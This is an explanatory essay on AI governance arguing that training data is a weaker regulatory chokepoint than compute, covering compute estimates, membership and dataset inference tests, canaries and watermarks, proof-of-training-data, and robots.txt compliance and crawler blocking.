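# Why training data is a weaker governance chokepoint than compute

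## What a governance chokepoint is, and how compute and data have been rated

Developers train a modern AI system by running a learning program over a very large body of examples, called training data, until the resulting model predicts, writes or acts as they want. The computing power that processes the examples, usually called compute, comes from specialised chips in data centres. A government that wants to know who is training a powerful system, or to stop someone from training one, could in principle track the chips and decide who gets them, or try to do the same with the data.

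Research on AI governance has mostly favoured chips over data as a chokepoint. The core argument is that chips are scarce physical objects that only a handful of firms know how to make, whereas anyone who holds a copy of some data can make another at almost no cost. The argument is good, but how well it holds depends a good deal on the kind of data, which can be anything from a public web page to a company's private archive.

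### What goes into a training run

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI, with human talent needed to produce and combine them. For a language model, the data is mostly text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units the model reads, which average about three quarters of an English word each. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, the model reads a stretch of tokens and predicts the next one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, according to how wrong the prediction was. The algorithms determine how tokens become predictions and how errors become adjustments, and compute carries out the arithmetic for both.

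That arithmetic is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations, so it is the same whether the chips take a week or a year. Chip makers also quote speed in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with this total.

A simple rule links the total to the size of the model and the amount of data:

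training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the number of operations per parameter per token. When the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of two operations. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass) takes about twice as many, which adds four. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, estimates compute this way, tripling the forward-pass count to include the backward pass. It leaves out attention, the operation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another, because attention typically takes less than 10% of the total. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls the rule "the standard approximation" and counts only the active parameters in mixture-of-experts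 models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, makes a convenient reference case, because Meta published the relevant figures. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, using up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule gives

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

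and Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵. The match is less impressive than it looks, since Meta may well have used the same rule, but it does show that anyone who knows the two inputs can reproduce the published total. As for the data, 15.6 trillion tokens would come to nearly 12 trillion words if all of it were English prose. It was not: about half the tokens carried general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% text in other languages.

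Meta chose the balance between model size and data by experiment. Its researchers trained small models, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, and found the size that gave the lowest prediction error for each budget. Extrapolating to their actual budget, they estimated an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta went on to use. In their fit, the best number of tokens grows as compute raised to the power 0.53, so a developer with a hundred times the compute would want roughly eleven or twelve times the data.

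That relation describes a developer who wants the lowest error from a given training budget, but many developers have other goals, such as a small model that is cheap to run. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 8 billion parameters, and *UberWeb* puts its training set at 36 trillion tokens, more than twice the data of the Llama run. But the rule gives only 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a twentieth of Llama's compute. Dataset size alone is therefore a poor guide to the scale of a training run.

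### Watching and refusing

The word "chokepoint" comes to AI policy from the study of trade and sanctions. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) examined how states use global economic networks to coerce others. They argue that these networks tend to grow unevenly, so that a few hubs acquire most of the connections and everyone else comes to depend on them. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or deny passage to those it wishes to harm, which they call the chokepoint effect.

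A state that can collect information through a network's hub cannot always use that hub to shut others out. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers, with the internet. When the United States and its allies agree, they can make SWIFT hand over information and cut off a bank or a country. The United States can also make the large American internet firms hand over information, even without its allies' consent, but it has no domestic institutions that would let it demand the exclusion of another state from the internet. What a state can do with a hub therefore depends on its legal power over the hub as well as on geography and market share.

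For AI inputs, it is useful to define a chokepoint more broadly, as a place in a supply chain where a few actors can both observe everyone who needs an input and refuse it to some of them. Whether an input has a chokepoint depends on its properties, and the ones that matter correspond fairly well to these two powers.

Detectability is how easily an outsider can find out that someone is gathering, holding or using an input, and it supports the power to watch. Excludability is how reliably someone can keep another party from using the input, and it supports the power to refuse. Few governments would want to watch or refuse everybody, so they need quantifiability to set a limit on an input that an inspector can check. Laws that attach duties to training above a stated number of FLOP depend on this property.

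Data can be excludable without being detectable by the government. A company that keeps a valuable archive on its own servers excludes its rivals quite effectively, while the government may not know the archive exists. The owner controls access for its own purposes, and a regulator gains nothing from that control unless the law gives the regulator some power over the owner.

Farrell and Newman also say that commodities are unlikely to follow the pattern they describe if they have a significant number of suppliers and don't need a shared network infrastructure. Text has millions of suppliers, while advanced chips have few.

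### The ratings

Sastry and colleagues rated each input to training on the three properties above and on a fourth, supply chain concentration, meaning how few firms control the steps that produce that input.

| Property | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low |

Compute is rated high on every criterion, and no other input, including algorithms and talent, is rated high on any. The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and the paper gives no procedure another group could use to repeat the scoring and compare results. How far to trust each rating therefore depends on the reasons given for it, which are much fuller for compute than for data.

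The paper argues that compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips wired together in one place, which takes up a lot of space and electricity. In its example, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Facilities on that scale need permits and power contracts, and most of them show up in satellite images. The paper acknowledges that an owner could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. It also acknowledges that nobody can tell from an image of a building whether the chips inside are training a model or serving web pages, so the government needs the operator to report their use.

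The case on excludability is even stronger. To use a chip, someone must possess it or rent time on it from whoever does, and the possessor can unplug it. Chips are also rivalrous, because capacity occupied by one customer's job is unavailable to anyone else during that time. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up each chip's operations per second, memory and speed of data exchange with neighbouring chips.

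Concentration then reinforces the other three, because a government has few companies to monitor. When the paper appeared, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics chips in data centres. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares AI chips with nuclear technology, the usual model for this kind of control. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters agree to restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three.

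For data, Sastry and colleagues argue in depth only about excludability. An owner can keep a dataset private before publication but loses most control afterward, because deleting the original does not remove the copies others have downloaded. The remaining controls are intellectual property law, contracts and criminal penalties, which work unevenly, especially across borders. Even on excludability, their main historical example concerns an algorithm rather than data. It is the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method.

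The other ratings in the data column rest on the general remark that data is intangible and easy to share. That remark partly justifies the "low" rating for detectability. It gives less support to the rating for quantifiability, where the paper contrasts compute with human talent and says little about datasets. The authors count chip makers in detail when assessing concentration, but they don't count the firms that collect and sell data. The ratings for data are therefore plausible but still need support.

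A "medium" rating places data below compute on excludability and quantifiability, but it doesn't mean that control of data is useless. Contracts and secrecy keep people from data every day. A single rating also averages over very different cases. Excludability is probably close to zero for a page on the open web and may be quite high for a hospital's patient records, so the average is of little use to a regulator who cares about one particular dataset.

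Compute's "high" rating does not mean that controlling it is enough to govern AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, in which Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors summarise the longer paper, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. It reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. A dangerous specialised model trained with that little compute would fall below any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary research.

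### Where the comparison came from, and who disputes it

The idea is a few years older than the scorecard. Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang with being among the first to point out, in 2018, what computing hardware might mean for AI governance. The division into data, algorithms and compute comes from Ben Buchanan's 2020 phrase "the AI triad". In 2021, Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier came close to the present argument in a list of research ideas. They noted that compute takes up physical space, uses a great deal of energy and comes from a concentrated supply chain, and that these features might make it easier to govern than talent, ideas or data.

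The agreement among these works is less independent than it may seem, because they share authors. Anderljung also co-wrote the 2024 paper and its summary, and Belfield also co-wrote the paper. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI. Heim and colleagues raise this point and call the resulting suspicion healthy.

Governments have already acted on compute. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, revising the rules more than once. These controls use compute to deny access. Attempts to use it for monitoring have met more setbacks. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required American companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January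 2025. The European Union's AI Act still uses training compute to identify general-purpose models that need closer scrutiny. More ambitious schemes, such as an international chip registry or hardware that enforces rules remotely, were only proposals when Sastry and colleagues described them in 2024.

Some researchers object to relying so heavily on compute. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that regulators are wrong to look only at model size and FLOP, and should also consider the size and content of datasets. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) go further in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* and propose regulating AI through its data, with duties on those who produce, sell and train on it.

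In the second proposal, Hausenloy and colleagues argue for data controls, yet they describe data as non-rival, often non-excludable and easy to replicate. People can store and move it with minimal hardware, on ordinary hard drives, which are much harder to oversee than a data centre. Because this description comes from advocates of data controls, it is better evidence for the low and medium ratings than another endorsement from the scorecard's own team would be. The disagreement is mainly over what a government can still achieve with an input that has those properties.

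## Whether anyone can see a dataset being gathered, held or used

A regulator cannot restrict or measure a dataset without knowing that it exists, so detectability matters before the other properties. An outsider could conceivably notice a dataset when a developer gathers it, stores it or trains on it. Sastry and colleagues rated the detectability of data as low, and that rating is right for gathering and storage. Training is a more mixed case, because a finished model carries statistical traces of its training text, and researchers have spent several years trying to read them.

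### Gathering

Much of the text in a large training set comes from the web. Developers collect it with crawlers, programs that request pages one after another and save them. Each request normally leaves a line in the website's server log with the time, the page, the visitor's network address and a label naming the visitor's software. A site owner can read the log to see how often crawlers visit and which pages they download.

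The log is much weaker evidence about who will train on the pages. The crawler's operator writes the label, and the web has no built-in way to check it. Some operators publish their network addresses so that owners can confirm a visit, but this helps only with operators who want to be recognised. Even an accurate label identifies only the company that copies the page. That company may put the copy into a search index, an archive or a training set, or pass it on. An owner who wants to block AI crawlers must also recognise them first.

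Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, crawls the web and publishes an archive that anyone can download. A website's log records Common Crawl's visit but not the developers who later train on the archive. Whoever hosts the archive may keep a record of downloads, but that record does not cover copies that people make from other copies.

Hausenloy and colleagues count the large technology companies among the main aggregators of data, along with specialists such as Common Crawl. A company that trains on material already on its own servers creates no outside traffic. When a developer buys data, at least the seller knows about it, and Hausenloy and colleagues propose requiring sellers of certain datasets to check who their customers are and tell the government. That would reveal purchases of those datasets, but not the gathering of the free text that makes up much of a general corpus.

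### Storing the corpus and housing the cluster

Llama 3.1 405B, the reference case, gives an idea of the physical difference between the two inputs. Its 15.6 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, come to

15.6 × 10¹² × 4 bytes ≈ 62 × 10¹² bytes, or 62 terabytes

An average English token takes up roughly four bytes as plain text, and software commonly uses the same amount of space to store a token as a number. The whole corpus would fit on three or four commercially available hard drives, which can hold more than 20 terabytes each, and the drives would use a few tens of watts in total. Copying it all over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 14 hours.

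The exact size depends on encoding and compression, but a published corpus suggests that the estimate is the right order of magnitude. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) searched the 8.3 tebibytes (about 9 terabytes) of released training data for OLMo 2 1B, an open model pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens. A developer that does its own crawling handles far more raw material before filtering. Still, plenty of ordinary organisations store data on that scale, and a drive full of text looks the same from the outside as any other drive.

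The chips are another matter. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, a number it rounds to 16,000. Sastry and colleagues give a power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight of these chips, so the cluster would need

16,384 ÷ 8 × 10.2 kilowatts ≈ 20,900 kilowatts, or 21 megawatts

before cooling, storage and networking. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about two fifths of its rated peak, the run takes

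3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.8 × 10⁶ seconds, or 67 days

This figure is idealised, since real runs suffer interruptions and don't use every chip throughout. But 21 megawatts for 67 days is about 34 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and the power company will certainly know it supplied that much. There are also few places to look. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. A 21-megawatt cluster would fit in a smaller facility, which makes the list of candidates longer, but an inspectorate could still work through it.

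For a run of this size, finding the chips is probably also the best way to find the data, because the developer has to bring the two together.

Compute can also be hard to detect. An owner might conceal a data centre, although Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated an underground AI supercomputer. They also warned that large training runs would become harder to detect if developers learned to spread them over many sites or use less powerful chips. Their case for detectability depends on training staying concentrated, which could change with new engineering.

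Finding a data centre also doesn't show what runs in it, since most data centres do ordinary computing as well as AI, and much of the AI computing is running finished models for users. Sastry and colleagues cite a Google estimate that running models accounted for 60% of the energy the company used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and estimates of 80 to 90% from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. These figures are old, but shares this large make busy chips weak evidence of training. Operators could report on their customers' work, though that raises privacy objections. Hausenloy and colleagues add that the technology to monitor chips reliably after they are allocated does not exist yet.

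Fine-tuning a model with open weights takes far less compute than training it from scratch, but it can still change the model's behaviour substantially, including for the worse. It can be done with a handful of chips and a small dataset, and neither would attract attention.

### Testing a finished model for one document

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text. Membership inference uses this effect to infer whether a model was trained on a given document. The tester runs the document through the model, combines the probabilities of its tokens into a score, and declares the document a member of the training set if the score passes some threshold.

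Researchers usually report a test's AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A more useful figure for accusing a particular developer is the share of members the test catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag only 1% of non-members.

The main difficulty is that models also assign high probability to text that is simply predictable, whether or not they trained on it. Comparisons between training text and other text can therefore go badly wrong if the two groups differ in some other way. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear case involving Min-K% Prob, a test that averages over only the least probable tokens in a passage. On a benchmark that compared older Wikipedia articles with articles from after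 2023, the test's AUC was about 0.7. On Wikipedia passages from a single period, split into training and held-out sets, it was close to 0.5. When the researchers replaced the older articles in the benchmark with held-out passages, which the model had never trained on, the AUC went back to 0.7, which showed that the test had been separating old text from new.

Later studies have tried to remove such differences. For *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used the OLMo 2 models because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data, so anyone can check which texts are members. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, and discarded non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. As a check, they tried to tell the two groups apart from the words alone and got an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance.

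Shi and colleagues ran 18 membership tests, which try to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC was 0.68. One of the two tests that reached it is among the simplest. It compares how improbable a text is under the model with how much an ordinary file-compression program can shrink it. Overall scores rose up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off, so larger models may not be easier to test. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other kinds of data. Deliberately mismatching the texts from inside and outside the training data moved AUCs by as much as 0.42, so a score on unmatched text is of very little use.

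A tester who has other models for comparison can do better. The likelihood ratio attack, one of the strongest methods, uses many reference models, some trained with the document and some without. The tester compares the document's scores in each group and checks which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to about a billion parameters to test this attack at scale. With 128 reference models per target and a single pass over the data, the highest AUC was 0.699, and it was only 0.553 for the largest model. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 barely helped. Repeating the training data did help, and the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained a small model with two passes over half the data instead of one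 pass over all of it.

No one will train 128 copies of a frontier model to check one document, so these results are best read as an upper limit on what similar methods that use less compute could do.

Banaei and colleagues ran what is probably the cleanest experiment so far. They repeated one official stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, covering 50 billion tokens, with the same data in the same order except for planned substitutions. For the substitutions, they prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to include in the training data. The reference was the institute's own run, without the substitutions. A real tester could never have a reference this good, because it is the same model trained without the documents in question.

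The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents in which neither had appeared in the earlier training data and the chosen one was then included once. Training on a document usually left a trace. In 85.4% of pairs, the included document gained more probability than its partner. The test's AUC was 0.767, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, it caught only 3.8% of members. A refined score that adjusts for the noise in each document's measurement raised this to 8.8%. Without a reference model, the best AUC was 0.566.

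A catch rate of 3.8% is even less useful when few of the documents tested were in the training data. If 200 out of 100,000 were, the test would correctly flag about 8 documents and wrongly flag about 1,000.

Detection rates also varied widely around the average. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Repetition made papers much easier to detect. The test caught 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times, though each of these two rates is based on only about a hundred pairs. Documents added near the start of the stage had lost at least 79% of their peak measured effect by the end, while later instruction training left 89% of the average effect in place. These results come from a single small model, and the rates could be quite different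 for a frontier system.

### Testing for a whole collection

Evidence too weak to show whether a model was trained on one document can still be convincing across many. In the same experiment, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. When they compared the mean score of 20 members with that of 20 non-members, the AUC reached 0.990. This is the most promising result in the area because authors, publishers and regulators generally care about collections.

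The usual method for testing whether a collection was used in training is dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues adapted to language models. The owner supplies the collection and similar text that is certainly not in the training data, such as unpublished drafts. The tester computes several membership scores for each passage, uses half the passages to find the combination of scores that best separates the two sets, and runs a statistical test on the other half to see whether the difference persists. Maini and colleagues tried this on Pythia, a family of open models with known training data. With about 1,000 passages, the test separated training text from held-out text for every part of the corpus with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in ten. Comparisons between two held-out sets produced no false positives. But a threshold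 of 0.1 is lenient for an accusation of wrongdoing, and few owners have unpublished text that matches their published work as closely as the held-out part of a research dataset matches the rest.

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, showed how much dataset inference depends on comparison text that matches the text being tested. They shuffled a single blogger's posts and split them into three groups. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on one group, used another as the comparison text and tested the third, on which the model had not trained. In all five versions of the experiment, dataset inference wrongly identified the third group as training data, with p-values of 0.002 or less, because the posts differed in topic. An unscrupulous author could produce the same error on purpose by choosing unsuitable comparison text.

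Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to train a text generator on the suspect collection and have it write the comparison text. Generated text has its own quirks, so they train two classifiers to tell it from the originals, one using only the words and the other also using the target model's scores. If the second does better, the difference should come from the target model's training data. They report high detection rates and few false positives, but the evidence depends on a fairly elaborate correction that the accused developer will want to dispute.

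Testing more documents does not correct a bad comparison and only makes the wrong answer look more certain. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the model also assigned higher probability to scientific papers that were never in its training data, because it had trained on other scientific papers. The average gain was 0.0421 on a logarithmic scale, and including a particular paper added another 0.0232. A tester without matched papers from the same field that were not in the training data would measure the two effects together.

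Access is the other obstacle. Anyone can compute the necessary probabilities for a model with open weights. For a closed model, the developer decides what users see, and *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) notes that complete output probabilities are usually unavailable. It offers a test that needs only generated text and matches other advanced tests on five open models, though this is a modest achievement given how those tests perform under controlled conditions. Maini and colleagues instead assume that a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, obtains these probabilities from the developer. Reference models are even harder to get. Banaei and colleagues needed 14 pairs instead of 13 when they used a second official run on the same data in a different order, and 87 when they had only the published model from before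 the stage began. An outsider would need most of the developer's data to build a close reference for a closed model, and that data is what the outsider is trying to find out about.

These tests also look for particular wording. Whether a model learned from another model's outputs is a separate question that needs other evidence.

### Marks planted in advance

Owners who think ahead can avoid the matching problem. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that three kinds of evidence are sound: random canaries, watermarked text, and the recovery of substantial passages of training data from the model.

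A canary is a made-up string that an owner plants in a document to test later whether a model was trained on it. The owner might generate 1,000 random strings of the same form, publish one chosen at random and keep the other 999 private. If the developer did not train on the published string, it is equally likely to take any rank when all 1,000 are ordered by the probability the model assigns them. It therefore has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. This false-positive rate follows from the random draw, so nobody has to argue about whether the comparison text is similar enough.

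Hausenloy and colleagues recommend canaries for data that could give a model dangerous abilities. The owner has to plant them before anyone copies the data, so they don't work for data already in circulation. Ordinary data cleaning may remove a canary because it looks like gibberish, and one that appears only once may leave too faint a trace to find.

Watermarks spread a mark through natural-looking text. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a method in which an owner publishes one watermarked rephrasing of a document and holds back others for comparison. Tests for false alarms, run on existing models that had not trained on the text, correctly gave high p-values. *LexiMark* (2025) substitutes individual words. Six marked records and six comparison records were enough for an average p-value below 0.05, but this was on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the marked text. A mark has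 much more influence in a small fine-tuning set than it would in a pre-training corpus of trillions of tokens. An owner who has marked their text can check an open model without its developer's cooperation, but checking a closed one raises the same problem of access as before.

### Checking the developer's own record

All these methods start from a text that someone already suspects was used in training, so they cannot produce a list of what went into a model. A government that wants such a list needs the developer to disclose its data and some way to confirm that the disclosure is true. Laws that require dataset summaries compel this disclosure only in outline.

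*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes proof-of-training-data, a procedure for checking a developer's record of what a model was trained on. The developer gives a verifier the dataset, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The procedure is meant to catch a false record with much less compute than repeating the whole training run. A government that routinely repeated runs would need as much compute as all the developers together.

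One check relies on the fact that a model fits examples best just after training on them. Choi and colleagues measure this for an example *d* and a checkpoint *W* as

memorisation(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out data − loss on *d*

where loss is the model's prediction error. If the record is true, the figure for each stretch of data should peak at the checkpoint that comes right after it. The verifier can see the pattern from only 1% of the examples. Another check looks at how far the model's parameters move between checkpoints. An odd jump marks a stretch that the verifier should train again and compare with the developer's version.

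The developer must also fix the order of the data in advance. It computes a digital fingerprint of the full dataset and uses it to generate the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples. Changing a single bit of the dataset would produce a completely different order, so a developer cannot easily invent a harmless dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

The new checks add about 1.3% to the compute of the original run, not counting any parts of the training that the verifier repeats. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or two weeks on a thousand H100s. A government could afford that for the few largest models. It is unknown whether the checks would work at that scale, because Choi and colleagues tested them on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on Pythia models with up to a billion.

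In those tests, the checks exposed records stitched together from separate runs and claims to have used more data than the developer really had. Retraining also revealed extra data in a single stretch of training when the addition was 50% more of the same kind of text, or 5% more of a different kind. Choi and colleagues do not give an overall rate of misses or false alarms, and they describe the tools as heuristics without a proof of security.

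The method can miss a modest amount of undeclared data if it is confined to a few stretches of the training run. That may often be tolerable for copyright, but it is a serious weakness for a regulator worried about dangerous knowledge, because the data that matters may be a small specialised dataset. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run and access to the developer's data, code and model, which few companies will want to show to a government, let alone a foreign one.

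The procedure also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Much of the training data is generated during the run, so the developer cannot fingerprint it beforehand.

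## Whether anyone can be kept from the open web or a leaked collection

A film on a subscription service is excludable, because the service can cut off anyone who stops paying. It isn't rivalrous, because a million subscribers can watch it at once. An AI chip is both excludable and rivalrous. A government can keep someone from an input only if the input is excludable, and how much it loses when someone gets access anyway depends on whether the input is rivalrous.

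Chip controls clearly leak. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. Its median estimate was 140,000, enough to fill eight clusters the size of the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. But smugglers have to buy, disguise and ship every additional chip. If customs officers seize 90% of a consignment of 16,000, the buyer is left with 1,600 chips and a tenth of the computing power.

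A leaked dataset is much worse for the enforcer. Anyone who holds it can give away a complete copy and still have their own. If every holder made one new copy a day, a single leaked copy would become 1,024 after ten days. Seizing 90% of them would leave about a hundred people with the whole dataset, and each could start again. Suppose investigators have a 90% chance of finding any given copy, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all of them is

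0.9ⁿ for *n* copies, or about 0.5% when *n* = 50

Anyone trying to recover a leaked collection wouldn't know how many copies to look for. Hausenloy and colleagues, who want governments to control data, concede that tracking every copy after a leak is nearly impossible.

### Asking crawlers to stay out

The first chance to exclude a developer from the open web comes when its crawler requests a page. The traditional tool is robots.txt, a text file at the root of a website that lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each may fetch. A site owner might use it to ask GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for gathering training text, to fetch nothing, and every other crawler to wait 30 seconds between pages.

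The robots.txt convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, codified it in 2022. Nothing enforces it, so a crawler that ignores the file still gets the page. Chowdhury (2026) adds in *terms.txt* that an owner can only allow or disallow a named crawler. The owner can't use the file to state a price, or to permit search but refuse training when one crawler does both.

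Website owners have still used robots.txt heavily. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined about 14,000 web domains behind three open training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 were those that contributed the most text, and 10,000 were a random sample of domains that appear in all three. They collected monthly archived copies of each domain's robots.txt from 2016 to April 2024.

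In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora came from domains that fully shut out an AI crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5 to 7%. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33% in a year, and among news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%. The rise began right after OpenAI and Google published names for their AI crawlers, which site owners could then block by name in robots.txt.

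These figures overstate the obstacle for any single developer, because Longpre and colleagues counted a domain as restricted if it fully blocked at least one of seven organisations. Among the largest domains in C4, those that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens. The share was 13.3% each for Anthropic and Common Crawl, and 4.1% for Meta. A developer that few site owners have heard of faces hardly any restrictions.

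Owners can also forbid crawling or AI training in their terms of service. Such terms covered 45 to 55% of the tokens, far more than robots.txt did, and the two often contradicted each other. Crawlers mostly ignore the terms, although an owner may be able to sue over them later.

More recent counts use different samples, so they can't extend the same trend line. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that almost 21% of the thousand most popular websites had rules for GPTBot in July 2025. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) covers a broader group of popular landing pages, where 12.7% of sites disallowed AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% disallowed all bots. Zyte sells web-scraping services and has an interest in the subject, but its figures suggest that about six in ten sites have neither restriction.

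*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), a study from Duke University, provides the best evidence on whether crawlers obey robots.txt. The researchers changed the file on one busy university website every two weeks. The first version was the site's ordinary file. The second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third asked most of them to stay in one part of the site, and the fourth asked most of them to fetch nothing. Under the last version, the researchers measured compliance as the share of a crawler's requests that went to robots.txt itself, the one file it was still allowed to fetch.

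Across all categories of bot, average compliance fell from 62% with the delay to 26% with the full ban, but among crawlers that gather AI training data it rose from 56% to 77%. GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot complied completely with the ban. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, complied in 3% of its requests, and Applebot in 4%, even though Apple promises to respect the file. The data come from a single site and include fairly few visits by some crawlers. Bots were also identified by the names they gave, and Kim and colleagues found signs of impostors using the names of respectable bots. Still, the results fit the earlier studies summarised in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), one of which found that major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt.

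Industry figures look worse but are harder to interpret. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times an earlier level. Digiday, citing TollBit, reports 30% for the last quarter of that year, while WIRED reports just over 13% for the same quarter. TollBit sells publishers tools for charging bots. Its totals also include assistants that fetch a page to answer one user's question, which is different from collecting a training corpus. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports TollBit's finding that about 15% of these page-fetching agents in Europe reached pages that owners had disallowed in the first half of 2026.

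The large American developers mostly don't crawl sites that ask them not to. Such requests help a newspaper that wants to be paid, but they are much less useful to a government trying to stop a developer that doesn't care about its reputation, because compliance is voluntary.

### Blocking and charging

A site can go further and refuse to send the page. A paywall requires a login, which makes an article excludable in the same way as the film, but it has the same weakness, since a subscriber can save a copy. To block crawlers from a page that anyone may read, the server has to tell them apart from people. It can reject requests from the network addresses of known crawlers, or set a puzzle that people find easy. Kim and colleagues note that crawlers can easily switch addresses and that AI has become good at the puzzles.

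Few owners could keep up with this alone, so many leave it to a network company. The most important one here is Cloudflare, which passes traffic between websites and their visitors. *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 Cloudflare announcement by Lee and Becker, puts the company's share at over 20% of web domains. Because Cloudflare sees the same crawler at many sites, it can recognise crawlers that would look like ordinary visitors to a single owner. Its chief executive said in December 2025 that it had blocked 416 billion AI bot requests since July, according to Search Engine Land. One persistent crawler can account for many of those requests, and nobody outside the company has audited the figure.

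A site can also fail to recognize a crawler. Chowdhury recounts that in August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of using undeclared crawlers and changing networks to reach sites that had disallowed its official crawler.

A crawler is harder to block when the site's owner relies on it for visitors. Googlebot gathers pages for both Google's search engine and its AI products, and Chowdhury puts Google's share of the visitors that search engines and similar services refer to websites at roughly 88%. An owner who blocks Googlebot to keep text out of training may lose most of those visitors.

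Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September 2026 Cloudflare would apply a site owner's strictest choice to crawlers that collect pages for both search and training. A site that blocked training would have blocked Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot altogether. The rule that took effect was milder, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*. Cloudflare moved sites that had been blocking training to a new setting called Disallow AI Training, which blocks crawlers that only collect training data. The setting lets the three mixed crawlers in for search and adds a request in robots.txt not to train on the pages. Owners can still block these three completely if they accept the loss of search traffic.

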